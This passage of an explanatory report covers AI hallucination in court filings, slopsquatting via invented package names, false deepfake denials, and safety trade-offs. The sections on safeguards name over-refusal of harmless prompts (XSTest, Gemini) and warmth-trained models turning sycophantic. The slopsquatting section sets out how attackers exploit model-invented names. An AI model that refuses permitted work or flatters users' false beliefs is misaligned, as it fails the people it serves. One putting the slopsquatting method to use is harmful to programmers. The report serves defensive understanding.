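| Challenge | The city reported the missing cases | Withdrawing the brief and admitting the error, which would have avoided months of further argument |
| Sanction | The court imposed a penalty | Nothing, since the city and the court had already lost the time |

Looking up a case is quick, and the court did it with ordinary tools. The same search before filing would have caught all four nonexistent cases, but the other seven are real, so someone had to read them to see that the filing misrepresented them.

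Giving a tool the right documents does not guarantee an accurate draft. In *United States v. Farris*, judges found inaccurate quotations and misrepresented rulings in an appeal brief made with Westlaw's CoCounsel. A staff member had uploaded the court documents and had the tool generate first drafts, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). A file name is a weak record of origin because anyone can change it. The judges removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment (State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, 2026).

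In a similar case, a lawyer in a New Mexico murder appeal gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The output included testimony from witnesses who did not exist, and he filed it. The state's highest court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. His client, who was serving a life sentence, had the most to lose. Software that looks up citations would have missed the error, because showing that the witnesses were invented required comparing the filing with the transcript.

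The Carnegie Mellon study coded fabricated court filings as both hallucination and improper use, since neither failure would have caused the harm alone. In several recent cases, the lawyer also misled the court afterwards, which is a third failure. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for an unchecked AI draft and for not being forthcoming about it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor over fabricated quotations and noted his lack of candour. This dishonesty is not misuse of a model, because it came after the model's output had caused harm, and a better model would not have made the lawyers more honest.

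These mistakes also harm other people. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who warned that invented opinions waste opponents' money and may damage the reputations of the judges they name as authors. The client does not always lose, though, because some lawyers are right despite citing invented cases.

### How many court cases there are

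The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of court decisions dealing with AI hallucinations. The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had reached 2,334 when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

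The number of new cases may have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the drop mostly to better models and tools, and thinks the total is not very large, all things considered.

The decline is not yet certain. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so if they cover the whole list, 944 cases date from before 2026. The list had only 712 at the end of December 2025, which would mean Charlotin found about 230 older cases later. He will probably find more from autumn 2026 too. The year as a whole is also still worse than 2025. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's count from the same list, shows US decisions involving a lawyer rising from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

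Charlotin's list leaves out errors that nobody caught or that no judge wrote about, but it still shows how much general incident databases miss. The Carnegie Mellon data contained about a dozen court cases of this kind, while the December 2025 version of Charlotin's list implies roughly 70 decisions before 2025 alone.

Some courts have begun trying to prevent these errors before documents are filed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The rule covers false quotations attributed to real cases as well as invented cases. Covering false quotations matters more as tools get better at finding real cases.

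### Software packages that models invent

An attacker can exploit a model's hallucination by publishing malicious software under a name the model invented. Programmers often download packages of ready-made code from public registries, where almost anyone can publish one under any unused name. A model that writes code may tell a programmer to install a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has noticed the invented name and registered it first, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

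Suppose the hospital's web team asks a chatbot for code to put Dr Tilbrook's clinic times into an online calendar, and it recommends an invented package called "clinic-cal-sync". The model has hallucinated, although no one has misused it. An attacker who publishes malicious code under that name may have used AI only to ask a few ordinary programming questions and see which names came up. Refusal training would not help, because every request was legitimate.

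The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* by having 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The average share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

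The names that appeared every time are the ones useful to an attacker. They also get past the safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado (2024) tested a harmless version of the attack. He registered "huggingface-cli", a name that models had repeatedly invented, and uploaded an empty package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also found the false installation command in the public instructions for an Alibaba project. The error had spread from chatbots to documents that people trust, so some programmers may have installed the package without ever asking a model.

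Checking that a cited court case exists helps a great deal, but the same check fails for a software package once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. A company can instead let its programmers install only approved packages, or hold back very new ones. Both measures protect against the attack whether the name came from a model, a typing error or a copied web page.

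Spracklen and colleagues reduced a DeepSeek model's rate of invented package names from about 16% to under 3% by training it further on valid package recommendations. But the retrained model also wrote correct code less often, so a developer would have to decide whether the safer recommendations were worth the loss in code quality. The models are now old, and the approved list does not reduce code quality in this way.

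### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Suppose Dr Tilbrook's former partner leaves her a voicemail threatening to ruin her. She plays it in court, and he replies that anyone can clone a voice now. No model produced the recording, so there is no output to correct, refuse or watermark. He is relying on the fact that other recordings are sometimes fake.

Chesney and Citron (2019) named this advantage the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes*. It grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warning people about fakes can make it easier to deny the truth. Such a dispute would fall under contested use in the incident study, along with cases of students wrongly accused of using AI.

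In 2023, lawyers for Tesla argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the safety of its driving software might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling", since it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said, and ordered Musk to testify about the statements. The same year, the Indian politician Palanivel Thiagarajan said that two audio clips, in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption, were machine-generated. Specialists who examined the clips for the news site Rest of World agreed that the second was authentic but could not determine whether the first was, because the recording was poor.

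The form of the evidence seems to affect whether such denials work. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video of it. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched the video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

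Detectors are risky here. If one wrongly flags the voicemail as AI-made, the former partner gains apparently scientific evidence for a false denial. A signed record made by the phone at the time or the phone company's log of the call would be much better for Dr Tilbrook, because neither depends on anyone's ability to hear whether a voice is real.

### Safeguards that go too far

The incident study's definition of guardrail failure includes safety features that create a new problem. In a famous example from February 2024, a measure against stereotypes led Google's image generator to produce historically false pictures and refuse some harmless requests. When users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, it returned pictures that included Black and Asian people. Google then stopped it from generating people at all. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then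 a senior vice president at the company, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended.

Researchers have studied unnecessary refusals more closely than any other conflict. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. They gave these prompts to Meta's Llama 2 with and without its standard system prompt, which included instructions to be safe.

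| Llama 2 | Refused completely | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instructions | 38% | 22% |
| Without them | 14% | 16% |

Both rows use the same model, so the instructions must have caused most of the extra refusals. The remaining 30% came from the model's training. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the prompts were designed to make models fail, so people asking ordinary questions would have been refused far less often.

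*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added different numbers of safety examples to the data used to train Llama models to follow instructions. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the total, made the models much safer without a noticeable loss of ability. With too many, the models began refusing safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found that those that refused the most harmful prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). This pattern doesn't always hold, since the later version of the weapons classifiers described earlier refused fewer harmless requests and was also harder to break. Developers can reduce both missed harmful requests and mistaken refusals by building a better classifier, but if they only make an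 existing one stricter, it will probably refuse more honest users.

### Does training for accuracy weaken refusals?

A hospital might train its chatbot further on thousands of correct answers about the heart to reduce the chatbot's medical errors. Even if none of those answers were harmful, the training could make the chatbot more willing to help with dangerous requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for a small Llama 2 model, although nobody had tried to remove the safeguards. This probably happened because the new examples all show requests being answered,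 which partly undoes the models' earlier training on when to decline.

Alpaca was not designed to reduce hallucination, so this experiment shows only that further training of almost any kind carries the risk. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied truthfulness directly. They found that making models more truthful often weakened their refusals, and traced this to parts of the network that handle both. When they protected the features involved in refusal during training, the models kept more of their safety. This is the most direct evidence of a conflict between accuracy and refusal, but it comes from fairly small open models, and a large developer that trains for both together may not see the conflict.

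A deployer can guard against the problem with little effort by repeating its safety tests after every round of training, even on harmless data. It can also add some safety examples to the training data, though the work on Llama models suggests that a few hundred may be better than a few thousand.

Training a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. A developer might reasonably want a warmer chatbot for people in distress. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user seemed sad. Training the models to sound colder did not have this effect, so the cause was probably the warmth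 rather than the retraining itself. Making the chatbot warmer without separately checking its advice could be worse for the frightened man with the heart tablets than leaving it unchanged.

### Retrieval can make answers less safe

Retrieval greatly reduced hallucinations in the cancer guideline study, but it can also make models less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B, a small model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

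Unsafe answers increased even when the documents found by the search were harmless. A passage about how the police track stolen cars, for example, could help a model explain how to avoid being tracked. Models also added their own knowledge, even when told to use only the documents. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse short harmful questions, and a question surrounded by several pages of reference text may not look like its training examples.

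The size of the effect varied a lot, so the Llama 3 result is a reason for caution with other models but not an estimate of their risk. The risk also depends on who can ask questions and what the system can search. A general assistant that searches the whole web could give a criminal far more help than a hospital chatbot that searches only its own staff biographies. In both cases, the hospital or company should test the complete product, because the model's safety score without retrieval may no longer apply.

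### Watermarks and the model's behaviour

A watermark that influences word choice can affect whether a model refuses a request. If the watermark makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "Sorry" at the start of a reply, the rest of the reply may change.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two kinds of watermark on four models in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. With a watermark, some models became more helpful but less safe, while others became too cautious and refused more requests. One of the watermarks leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over many keys. This doesn't help a company that uses a single key, because that key makes certain words more likely in certain places every time.

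Watermarks can also reduce accuracy. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, tested marked-list methods like the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Performance fell by 10% to 20% on average on classification tasks, and by about 7% on multiple-choice questions. The drops are large because the whole answer may be a single word, and the watermark can push the model towards the wrong one.

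Users' ratings in Google's SynthID-Text trial showed no loss of quality, but that watermark alters the model's output less than some others do. Ratings of ordinary answers also don't show how the model handles a harmful request, such as a request for a poison, so a developer still needs to test refusals with the watermark switched on.

Verma and colleagues also found a remedy, in which the software generates two to four watermarked replies, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This restored the models' original behaviour or improved on it, and the watermark remained detectable. However, the company has to generate several replies to each prompt.
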